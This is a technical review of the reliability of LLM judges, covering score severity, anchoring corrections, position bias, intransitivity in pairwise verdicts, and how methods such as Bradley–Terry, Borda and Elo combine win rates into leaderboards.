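Two judges can put answers in a similar order and still disagree about how good they are. Sunkavalli (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered study of 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam. Twelve judges scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human graders and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant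 difference in scores doesn't affect correlation.

Trained human raters differ much less in severity than AI judges do. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained raters differed by about 1 per cent of the scale, while the highest and lowest averages among 11 AI judges were 15 to 33 per cent apart. Eleven raters will usually have a wider range than two, but the AI judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair.

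Severity also changed between versions of a model:

| Judge and successor | Average gap from human score | Change | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
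| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 to −40 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

An evaluator who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see scores fall by 13 per cent of the scale with no change in the essays. These shifts barely affect the correlations. Quadratically weighted kappa, a stricter measure of agreement, changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would also stay the same.

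If one version of one judge scores every model, a constant difference in severity cancels out. If different judges score different models, a statistical model can estimate severity and quality together. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which is equivalent to

log [ P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ] = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

where θ is the ability of the model that wrote the answer, δ the difficulty of the prompt, α the severity of the judge and τ(k) the threshold for reaching grade *k*. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the method does not treat the grades as an interval scale. It does need judges that use the whole scale. As *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out, a judge that only gives 3s, 4s and 5s provides no data on the lower thresholds.

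A simpler remedy is to have the judge score some essays that people have already graded, then subtract the average gap between its scores and theirs from its later scores. Without correction, the judges' typical error (root mean square) was 191 points. Using ten of these anchor essays reduced it to 167, using 30 reduced it to 162, and using 100 reduced it to 160. Fitting a straight line to 100 anchors, instead of subtracting a constant, reduced it to 154. Anchoring each version separately also removed, on average, the 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

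Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with the human graders about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent. Averaging repeated scores does not solve this either, since it makes a judge's score more stable but no closer to the human one.

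A constant correction also assumes that a judge is equally severe on good and bad essays. On two of the four English sets, every judge was relatively harsher on better essays, which narrows the range of its scores. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth the typical judge was relatively harsher on worse essays. A correction based on one kind of writing may therefore fail on another.

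### Inflated scores

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, but some judges also gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. Scores also varied when the researchers repeated each rating ten times, and even the steadiest judges gave their most common score only 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

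High scores in a narrow range produce many ties. The study reports how often the preferred answer scored higher, and how often it scored at least as high, so the difference between the two is the share of ties:

| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
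| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale is useful only if the judge can tell the answers apart. The longer scale helped Llama, which resolved most of the extra pairs correctly, but for InternLM it mainly turned ties into guesses.

Girrbach and colleagues tried three ways to recover finer differences from inside the model. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. They also asked the judge whether the answer was good and used the probability of "yes". Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the model's internal activity. Across ten sets of paired answers, weighting by probability raised average accuracy from 76 to 80 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74 to 80 per cent for Phi-4, compared with ordinary scores with ties broken at random. But it lowered Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 74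 to 64 per cent and failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained as a judge. Probes reached 78 per cent for Qwen and 73 per cent for Prometheus, but they require training data and access to the model's internals.

Probability-weighted scores still assume an interval scale. If a judge is split evenly between 5 and 1 for one answer, and between 3 and 4 for another, the averages are 3 and 3.5. Recoding 5 as 8 raises the first average to 4.5 and reverses the order, as it did for models X and Y.

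An evaluator could avoid this by asking how often a score drawn for one answer would exceed a score drawn for the other, which depends only on the order of the grades. But this method can bring back cycles. Suppose the judge is equally likely to give answer A a 2, 4 or 9, answer B a 1, 6 or 8, and answer C a 3, 5 or 7. Then A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each with a probability of 5/9. Comparing average scores rules out the cycle, but only by assuming how large the gaps between grades are.

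### TrustJudge

A judge's scores can also contradict its own comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) count a conflict when the scores and the comparison favour different answers, or when only one of them produces a tie. They found conflicts in 23.32 per cent of pairs when Llama 3.1 70B scored answers from 1 to 5. Their TrustJudge method calculates both the scores and the comparisons differently, without retraining the judge.

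For scores, it asks the judge to use a finer scale, usually up to 100, and takes the expected value:

S = r × sum of [ s′ × p(s′) ]

where *s′* runs over the possible scores, p(s′) is the judge's probability for each one, and *r* shrinks the result to the width of the original scale. The probabilities must add up to 1. In one of the paper's examples on a 5-point scale, the judge gives a 3 a probability of 62 per cent and a 4 a probability of 38 per cent, so the usual score is 3 but the expected score is 3.38. The published formula exponentiates the probabilities before normalising them, which would pull every score towards the middle of the scale if taken literally, but the paper's proofs use the plain average given here.

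For comparisons, the usual method records a tie when the two orders disagree. TrustJudge instead adds up the probabilities from both orders:

m(k) = p₁(k) + p₂(−k)

Here *k* is 1 if the first answer wins, −1 if the second wins and 0 for a tie, and the minus sign accounts for the swapped positions. The outcome with the largest total becomes the verdict. Suppose the judge gives A 60 per cent, B 30 and a tie 10 in one order, and A 40 per cent, B 50 and a tie 10 in the other. The usual method records a tie, but TrustJudge picks A, by 100 to 80. An alternative version uses the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, meaning that the judge assigns the text a higher probability per token.

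| Judge | Conflicts, usual score | Conflicts, G-Eval | Conflicts, TrustJudge | Intransitive sets of five, usual method | Intransitive sets of five, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% | 24.33% | 6.01% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% | 54.69% | 17.76% |

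G-Eval, an older method that also weights scores by their probabilities, achieves most of the fall in conflicts without TrustJudge's refinements. It reduced Llama 3.1 70B's conflict rate to 15.77 per cent. Breaking ties also helps. When two answers get the same whole-number score but the comparison picks a winner, the result always counts as a conflict. Expected scores rarely tie, so even a random ordering of the two answers would match the comparison half the time.

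Ties may explain even more of the fall in intransitivity from 15.22 to 4.40 per cent. Wang and colleagues count a set of five answers as intransitive if any three of them contain a contradiction, including cases where A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. They report that most violations involved ties of this kind. As with Luce's coffee drinker, this pattern need not be a real contradiction.

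Under the usual method, position bias alone can create this pattern. Suppose A, B and C have underlying scores of 1.6, 0.8 and 0, and the judge picks the first answer unless the second is better by more than 1. Swapping the order changes the verdict for A and B and for B and C, so the usual method records both pairs as ties. A beats C in both orders, so the three results violate transitivity. If the judge's probabilities reflect the same scores and bias, adding them gives the order A, B, C, with no violation.

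Breaking each tie with a coin toss would remove three quarters of these violations and turn the rest into cycles. In a separate test that used one criterion at a time and counted sets of three answers, TrustJudge reduced Llama 3.1 70B's rate from 18.29 to 5.48 per cent, a fall of 70 per cent. Coin tosses would do somewhat worse overall, since they would also create cycles among answers that all tied, but a fall of this size is still weak evidence of better judgment.

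Agreement with human-checked verdicts is a better test. With TrustJudge, it rose from 80.42 to 81.61 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B and from 72.06 to 78.91 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. But this measure counts every tie as an error, so breaking ties at random would also raise it. The study does not compare TrustJudge with random tie-breaking, so it does not show how much TrustJudge adds beyond that.

### Is scoring safer than comparing?

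In April 2025, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features affect a judge's comparisons more than its scores. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. The rewrite reversed the preference about 35 per cent of the time when the judge compared the answers directly, and about 9 per cent of the time when it scored them separately. The results were similar for all three features and all four judges, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

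Low sensitivity could explain part of this advantage, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never reverse a preference. Tripathi and colleagues partly addressed this by testing judges on answers that either followed a set of formatting instructions or broke some of them. Judges could usually identify the better answer through both scoring and comparison. Making the flawed answer more assertive made comparisons much less accurate, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but had little effect on scores. Judges could therefore detect at least some differences in quality when scoring, although a formatting error is easier to see in a single answer than a weak argument.

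When both answers followed all the instructions, scoring produced a tie in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, while comparing produced one in only 2 to 7 per cent. Comparisons can therefore produce a winner when there is no relevant difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The average scores these models gave to two sets of answers did not differ significantly, but the models still picked winners in comparisons and often changed the winner when asked again.

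But ties can hide real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 59.8 per cent of 7,000 pairs. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, one answer had a higher reference score in the dataset. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9 per cent of the time and was right 78.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3 per cent on the smallest differences to 94.1 per cent on the largest.

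GPT-5 was much better at choosing between two answers when it compared them than when it scored them. Scoring achieved 21.1 per cent of the possible improvement over a random choice, and comparing achieved 61.2 per cent. Both figures were raised by 500 easy pairs, out of 7,000, that included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Comparing did not always help when GPT-5 had to choose among four answers.

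Comparisons can also end in ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared texts by their relevance to a search query and declared ties in about 24 to 45 per cent of cases. When they picked a winner, they were right at least 85 per cent of the time.

The two methods fail in different situations. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately added irrelevant differences, while Landesberg looked at pairs that differed in quality according to the reference scores. In practice, an evaluator rarely knows which situation applies. *Pair Difficulty Matters* includes pairs of student essays with the same human grade. Five of the six judges picked the same winner in both orders for 62 to 78 per cent of these pairs, more often than random guessing would. These judges may have detected real differences too small to affect a whole-number grade, or consistently favoured something irrelevant,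 such as length.

Comparing is therefore reasonable for choosing among ordinary drafts, where small differences in quality matter and nobody is trying to please the judge. Scoring is safer when developers can tailor answers to the judge's preferences. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive. The models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, but the change had less effect on a ranking based on scores.

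A judge can also score two answers while looking at both. *MENLO* (2025) tested how natural answers sounded in 47 languages and found that scoring them in pairs made judges up to 18 percentage points more accurate at identifying the preferred answer than scoring each one alone. But an answer's score can then depend on the answer next to it. An evaluator could instead score each answer alone and compare only those that tie for the top score. Irrelevant features could then sway comparisons only between tied answers, although those comparisons could still form a cycle.

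## When can pairwise win rates be combined into one ranking?

A leaderboard combines pairwise win rates into a single ranking of models. The conditions of choice theory apply to these win rates as they do to verdicts on single answers, except that p(A,B) is now model A's win rate against model B over all the prompts in a benchmark. An evaluator can safely conclude more from win rates that meet stricter conditions.

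### What each condition allows

Under weak stochastic transitivity, the models can be ranked so that each one wins at least half its comparisons with every model below it. A standard sorting procedure can find this majority order and, with more than three models, never needs to compare every pair. Strong stochastic transitivity makes two simpler methods safe: ranking models by their win rates against one fixed baseline, and ranking them by Borda score, which is a model's average win rate against all the others.

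The size of a lead is meaningful only under an even stricter condition. Leaderboards often report Bradley–Terry scores on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points stands for a win rate of 64 per cent. This holds for every pair only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent, and A beats C 85 per cent, which satisfies the strong condition. An evaluator who compared A and B only with C would find odds of 17 to 3 for A and 4 to 1 for B. The Bradley–Terry model would then predict odds of 17 to 12 for A against B, a win rate of 59 per cent instead of the true 70. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a somewhat broader class of models, in which the win rate can be any increasing function of the difference between two scores. Score gaps are meaningful in all these models, but the evaluator has to know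 the function to convert them into win rates.

The strong condition also helps when data are scarce, because the results for one pair limit what the results for other pairs can be. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, under this condition, the average error in estimated win probabilities shrinks as more items are compared, even with about one verdict per pair. Under the moderate and weak conditions, the error stays above a fixed level no matter how many items there are.

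### Ranking against a fixed baseline

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one baseline, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of models instead of its square. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and D is the baseline. Under the strong condition, A's win rate against D cannot be lower than B's:

- If B wins at least half its comparisons with D, the strong condition applies to the chain A, B, D, so p(A,D) is at least p(B,D).
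- If B wins less than half against D and A wins at least half, A's win rate is higher.
- If both win less than half, the strong condition applies to the chain D, A, B. D's win rate against B is then at least its win rate against A, so B does no better against D than A does.

The converse is also true. If no baseline reverses the order of any pair, the strong condition must hold. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. With C as the baseline, A must do at least as well as B, so p(A,C) is at least p(B,C). With A as the baseline, B must do at least as well as C, so p(A,C) is at least p(A,B). Together, these two requirements are the strong condition.

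The guarantee also holds for Borda scores. If A beats B more than half the time, A does at least as well as B against every other model and better in their direct comparison, so A has the higher average win rate.

When the strong condition fails, ranking by win rate against a baseline can reverse the order of two candidates. Suppose A beats D 80 per cent of the time, B beats D 75 per cent, and B beats A 55 per cent. The majority order is B, A, D, so the weak condition holds, as does the moderate one. The strong condition fails because it requires B to beat D at least 80 per cent of the time. An evaluator who used D as the baseline would rank A above B, although B wins most of their direct comparisons.

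Borda scores still put B first in this example, at 65 per cent against 62.5 for A. But if we add two more weak models with the same results as D against A and B, A's average rises to 71.25 per cent and B's to 70, which puts A first. Adding weak models can therefore change the order of two strong ones, even though the strong models themselves haven't changed.

### Averaging over prompts

Win rates can form a cycle even if the judge never contradicts itself within a prompt. Suppose the judge ranks three models, from best to worst, as A, B, C on a coding prompt; B, C, A on a poem; and C, A, B on a legal question. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two prompts out of three. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with prompts in place of voters. No single ranking can agree with all three majorities, so separate rankings for code, poetry and law would tell users more.

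If a judge ranks three models consistently on each prompt, the triangle inequality limits the sum of the three win rates around a cycle to 200 per cent. If the sum is higher, the judge must have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A on some prompts.

Averaging can also hide contradictions. Suppose the judge ranks the models A, B, C on 90 prompts out of 100, produces a cycle on five (A over B, B over C, C over A), and produces the reverse cycle on the other five. Each model in a pair wins on five of the ten cyclic prompts, so A beats B, B beats C and A beats C on 95 prompts each. When the two directions are equally common, cycles pull win rates towards 50 per cent without changing the order. If all ten cycles ran in the first direction, A would still beat C on 90 prompts.

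### Twenty models on AlpacaEval

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether contradictions on single prompts affect a leaderboard. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now long superseded, judge 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. They derived each preference from the probabilities the judge gave to the two models' labels. They called the judge twice with the answers in each order, averaged the results, and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

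They then chose four sets of three models with wide or narrow gaps in ability. The table shows how many prompts led to contradictory verdicts, with and without the rule for ties.

| Models | Gaps | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral 7B | wide, wide | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | wide, narrow | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
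| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral 7B | narrow, wide | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | narrow, narrow | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Ties account for most of the contradictions. The count includes cases where A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C, which a judge with a fixed threshold would produce. GPT-3.5-Turbo had so many contradictions because it mostly chose by position, so averaging the two orders left its preferences close enough to 0.5 to count as ties. Without the tie rule, its cycles were about as rare as GPT-4-Turbo's, so these results do not show that the weaker judge was more cyclic.

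Xu and colleagues also measured how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. For each of the three pairs in a triple, they calculated the probability implied by the other two pairs and measured its distance from the observed probability with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average of the three distances, called the soft non-transitivity deviation, ranged from 0.112 to 0.143 for GPT-4-Turbo and from 0.259 to 0.265 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

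The name is misleading because a perfectly transitive judge can have a large deviation. Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each 99 per cent of the time, which meets the strong condition. A and B do equally well against C, so the Bradley–Terry model implies that A should beat B 50 per cent of the time, not 99. This judge's deviation is about 0.13 with natural logarithms and 0.19 with base 2, at least as high as most of GPT-4-Turbo's deviations.

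#### Position and reasoning

Position bias was involved in nearly all the contradictions. For the three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs on 217 prompts. Only one of those prompts produced a contradiction, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position is not the only cause, but a single prompt is weak evidence for another cause. Judging each pair in both orders, instead of in one chosen at random, cut GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17 to 44 per cent, depending on the models.

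Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering raised the number of prompts with the same winners in both orders from 217 to 301, but it also raised contradictions from 68 to 153. All the extra contradictions came from prompts where position still mattered. After reasoning, the judge may give its chosen answer a probability near 1, so opposite verdicts in the two orders average to almost exactly 0.5, which the tie rule counts as a tie. This can't be the full explanation, since contradictions also rose from 23 to 47 without that rule. Giving the judge a checklist for each prompt hardly helped, with 64 contradictions under the tie rule and 23 without it.

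#### From single prompts to the leaderboard

The averaged win rates of the 20 models contained no cycles. When the researchers instead kept one randomly chosen call for each comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The weak condition therefore held once the judge saw both orders, as one would expect from averaging when few prompts are contradictory.

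Yet the choice of baseline changed the ranking. The researchers ranked the models 20 times, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20 per cent of the models kept the same position in every ranking. On average, 61 per cent of the models had the same position in a given pair of rankings.

These figures overstate the effect of intransitivity. When two models next to each other in the ranking swap places, both count as having moved. Some swaps would also occur by chance with 805 prompts, since the difference between two models' win rates against a baseline can have a standard error of up to about 2.5 percentage points. Even a perfectly transitive judge would therefore produce different rankings from different baselines, especially among models of similar strength.

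Comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model brought the ranking slightly closer to the human one from Chatbot Arena. The table gives Kendall's tau and the equivalent number of pairs, out of 190, that are in opposite order in the AI and human rankings. Length control statistically corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Method | Without length control | With length control |
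|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's fixed baseline | 0.632 (35 pairs) | 0.821 (17 pairs) |
| All pairs, Bradley–Terry | 0.684 (30 pairs) | 0.863 (13 pairs) |

Replacing the fixed baseline corrected four or five pairs, while controlling for length corrected 17 or 18. A shared bias towards long answers therefore distorted this leaderboard more than the choice of baseline did, even though such a bias is transitive.

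#### Fewer comparisons

A Swiss-system tournament gets most of the benefit of comparing every pair with fewer comparisons, by matching competitors with similar results so far. In Xu and colleagues' version, a new model first faces a random opponent. The evaluator then fits a Bradley–Terry model, picks the unused opponent with the closest score, and repeats. The number of opponents is the base-2 logarithm of the number of models already ranked, rounded up. Ranking 20 models this way takes 65 pairings instead of 190, and the result agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the ranking from all pairs did. In *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models on their skill as therapists, four Swiss rounds also gave nearly the same ranking as all pairs, at about twice the efficiency.

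### Which baseline works best?

Even if a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, some baselines make it easier to tell models apart than others. Suppose two models' scores differ by 0.5. Their win rates are 50 and 62 per cent against a baseline with the same score as the weaker model, but 4.7 and 7.6 per cent against a baseline 3 points above it. Detecting the difference takes more than four times as many prompts with the stronger baseline, because it wins nearly every comparison with both models.

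In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 120B, compared every pair of 22 models, making 866,250 comparisons in all. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, as the baseline, the resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the ranking from all pairs. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst baseline, with a tau of 0.818. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so its results on those prompts couldn't be used to tell the other models apart.

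A prompt helps distinguish two models only if the judge's verdicts on them against the baseline differ. On average, the verdicts differed on 45 per cent of prompts with o3 as the baseline and 61 per cent with o3 Mini, the highest share for any baseline. If the better model comes out ahead on 55 per cent of the prompts where the verdicts differ, an evaluator needs 617 such prompts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That requires a total of about 1,010 prompts with o3 Mini or 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains.

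Choosing a baseline mattered about as much as choosing a judge. Agreement with the human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges when they compared all pairs. But comparing all pairs did little by itself to bring the ranking closer to human votes. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the all-pairs ranking had a tau of 0.495 with the human ranking, while single-baseline rankings averaged 0.480.

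Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are no more than three models, because this takes no more comparisons than testing each model against an outside baseline. For a longer leaderboard, they suggest using a mid-ranking model as the baseline, which an evaluator can identify with a trial on as few as ten prompts. The baseline needs to be replaced regularly, because a model that is average today may be too weak to distinguish between next year's models.

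### What the Bradley–Terry model does with contradictions

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. At the best fit, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

wins of i = sum over j of m(i,j) × p(i,j)

where m(i,j) is the number of comparisons between models *i* and *j*, and p(i,j) is the fitted win probability. Given the schedule of comparisons, the scores depend only on each model's total wins. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, illustrate this with a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win. Reversing all three results still leaves each with one win, so the scores do not change. The fit therefore produces an equally tidy set of scores whether the verdicts contain many cycles or none.

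In a balanced round robin, where every pair is compared the same number of times, the model with more wins always gets the higher Bradley–Terry score. A higher score raises the fitted win probability against every opponent, so the equation can hold only if the model also has more wins. Bradley–Terry and Borda therefore produce the same ranking. In the SummEval study, for example, the two methods agreed equally well with the human ranking for each of the four judges.

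With an uneven schedule, the ranking can depend on which pairs the evaluator compared. Among the three models in the baseline example, B beats A 55 per cent of the time, but A does better than B against D. The table shows two schedules with the same win rates.

| Comparisons of A with B | Comparisons of each with D | A's wins | B's wins | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 130 | B |
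| 20 | 100 | 89 | 86 | A |

A takes the lead whenever the evaluator compares A with B less than half as often as it compares each of them with D. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, an uneven schedule of comparisons would make the scores less precise but would not systematically favour A or B. Public leaderboards usually have uneven schedules, because new models keep arriving and popular ones appear more often.

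A model that has won all its comparisons has no finite score, because raising its score always improves the fit. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* suggests reporting the share of comparisons each model would be expected to win if it were compared with all the others equally often. This share is a Borda score calculated from the fitted probabilities, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

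The evaluator also has to decide whether to fit the ranking to whole verdicts or to the judge's probabilities. Xu and colleagues found that probabilities agreed slightly better with human votes, with a tau of 0.684 against 0.663, a difference of two pairs. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found that whole verdicts did better for several small judges on SummEval. This advantage was generally larger for judges with more cycles, perhaps because those judges' probabilities were less reliable than their choice of winner.

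### Ranking methods compared

If the true win rates satisfy the strong condition and the schedule is balanced, all the common methods produce the same order, apart from ties. If the strong condition fails, the methods can disagree. The last column below shows the result of each method for the five-model example, in which B beats A 55 per cent of the time, but A wins 80 per cent of its comparisons with the three weak models and B wins only 75 per cent.

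| Method | How it ranks | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | By average win rate against all the others | A |
| Bradley–Terry, balanced schedule | By scores fitted to total wins | A |
| Copeland | By the number of opponents a model beats more than half the time | B |
| Schulze | By the strongest chain of majority wins leading from one model to another, where a chain is as strong as its narrowest win | B |
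| Minimum feedback arc set | By the order that contradicts the fewest majority wins, or those with the smallest total margin | B |

Borda and Bradley–Terry reward large wins, while Copeland counts a 51 per cent win rate the same as a 99 per cent one. Neither ranking is wrong, because B is the better choice for someone deciding between A and B, while A has the better record against the whole field.

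Copeland, Schulze and minimum feedback arc set all recover the majority order whenever one exists, but they handle cycles differently. Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 65 per cent, and C beats A 52 per cent. Under Copeland, each model has one win, so all three tie. Schulze ranks them A, B, C. It places A above C because the weakest win in the chain from A through B to C is 65 per cent, which is stronger than C's direct win of 52 per cent. A minimum feedback arc set weighted by margin gives the same order, because it removes C's win over A.

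Ranking items by the number of comparisons they win needs the fewest assumptions. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that this works well without any assumption about the choice probabilities. The paper calls it the Copeland method, but the method counts individual verdicts rather than pairwise majorities, so with repeated comparisons it estimates the Borda order.

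#### Elo, Glicko and uneven votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared four ranking methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena and SLAM. The Chatbot Arena data had 244,978 votes on 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 votes per model. SLAM is a controlled set of 2,858 comparisons between 11 models, and each model had just over 500 votes.

After each vote, Elo adjusts the two models' ratings by a constant *k* times the difference between the actual and expected result. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the votes. Glicko also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, so ratings based on few votes move more. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between models, usually towards the winner of a random comparison, and models where more walkers end up rank higher.

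| Method | Triples in the majority order, Arena | Triples in the majority order, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley–Terry most often kept three models in the order that the majority votes implied. A random ranking would do so for one triple in six. The methods were also scored on how closely their predicted number of wins matched the actual number in votes not used for fitting. On this score, all the methods did about equally well on the balanced data, but Bradley–Terry did worse than Elo and Glicko on Chatbot Arena.

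Daynauth and colleagues attribute this to the uneven schedule, which they say led Bradley–Terry to overrate strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo. Yet a correctly fitted Bradley–Terry model reproduces each model's total wins in the fitted data, so overrating should show up mainly on particular pairs. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley–Terry for most others. They advise against Elo despite its good predictions, because its rankings were unstable even when averaged over more than 1,000 shuffles of the votes. The choice of method can matter more than refinements to a single method. For example, correcting for related models in Chatbot Arena barely changed the order.

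#### Removing cycles from the data

An evaluator can also remove contradictions before ranking. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison and added up the arrows from several judges to give each arrow a weight. They then removed arrows to break every cycle, trying to remove as little total weight as possible, and ranked each item by how many others it could reach along the remaining arrows. Finding the best set of arrows to remove is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so they used an approximation.

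When GPT-4o compared ten answers to a problem, its verdicts contained at least one cycle on 64 per cent of programming problems and 38 per cent of mathematics problems. But ten answers make 120 triples, each of which could form a cycle, and all ten may be correct, which forces the judge to choose between equally correct answers.

Removing cycles helped less than combining judges. Three small judges each picked from ten answers and averaged 52.0 to 52.7 per cent across five benchmarks. Combining their verdicts raised the average to 54.9 per cent, and then removing cycles raised it to 56.1. In a ranking of 30 models, removing cycles from the combined verdicts of four judges raised the average correlation with AlpacaEval's leaderboard from 0.707 to 0.725. That leaderboard is also produced by an AI judge, using a fixed baseline. On SummEval, repairing cycles did not reliably bring rankings closer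 to human ones.

Hu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true order with high probability given enough judges. The proof assumes that each judge gets any true preference right more than half the time and that judges make mistakes independently. Judges that share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, violate the second assumption. They may also agree on a wrong order that contains no cycles to remove.

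### Changing the judge

Even if one judge's verdicts produce a ranking without contradictions, another judge may produce a different ranking. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in a preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Five judges compared answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, each of which already had a human vote. The contests covered nine models and 33 of the 36 possible pairs. Each judge saw the answers in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the contest counted as a tie. Han and Kim then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to each judge's verdicts and to the human votes.

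In the table, kappa measures agreement with single human votes beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. Human votes showed a statistically significant winner on 23 pairs. The last column gives the number of those pairs on which the judge also found a significant winner, and how often that winner matched the human one.

| Judge | Kappa | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairs in the opposite order (of 36) | Correct winners |
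|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
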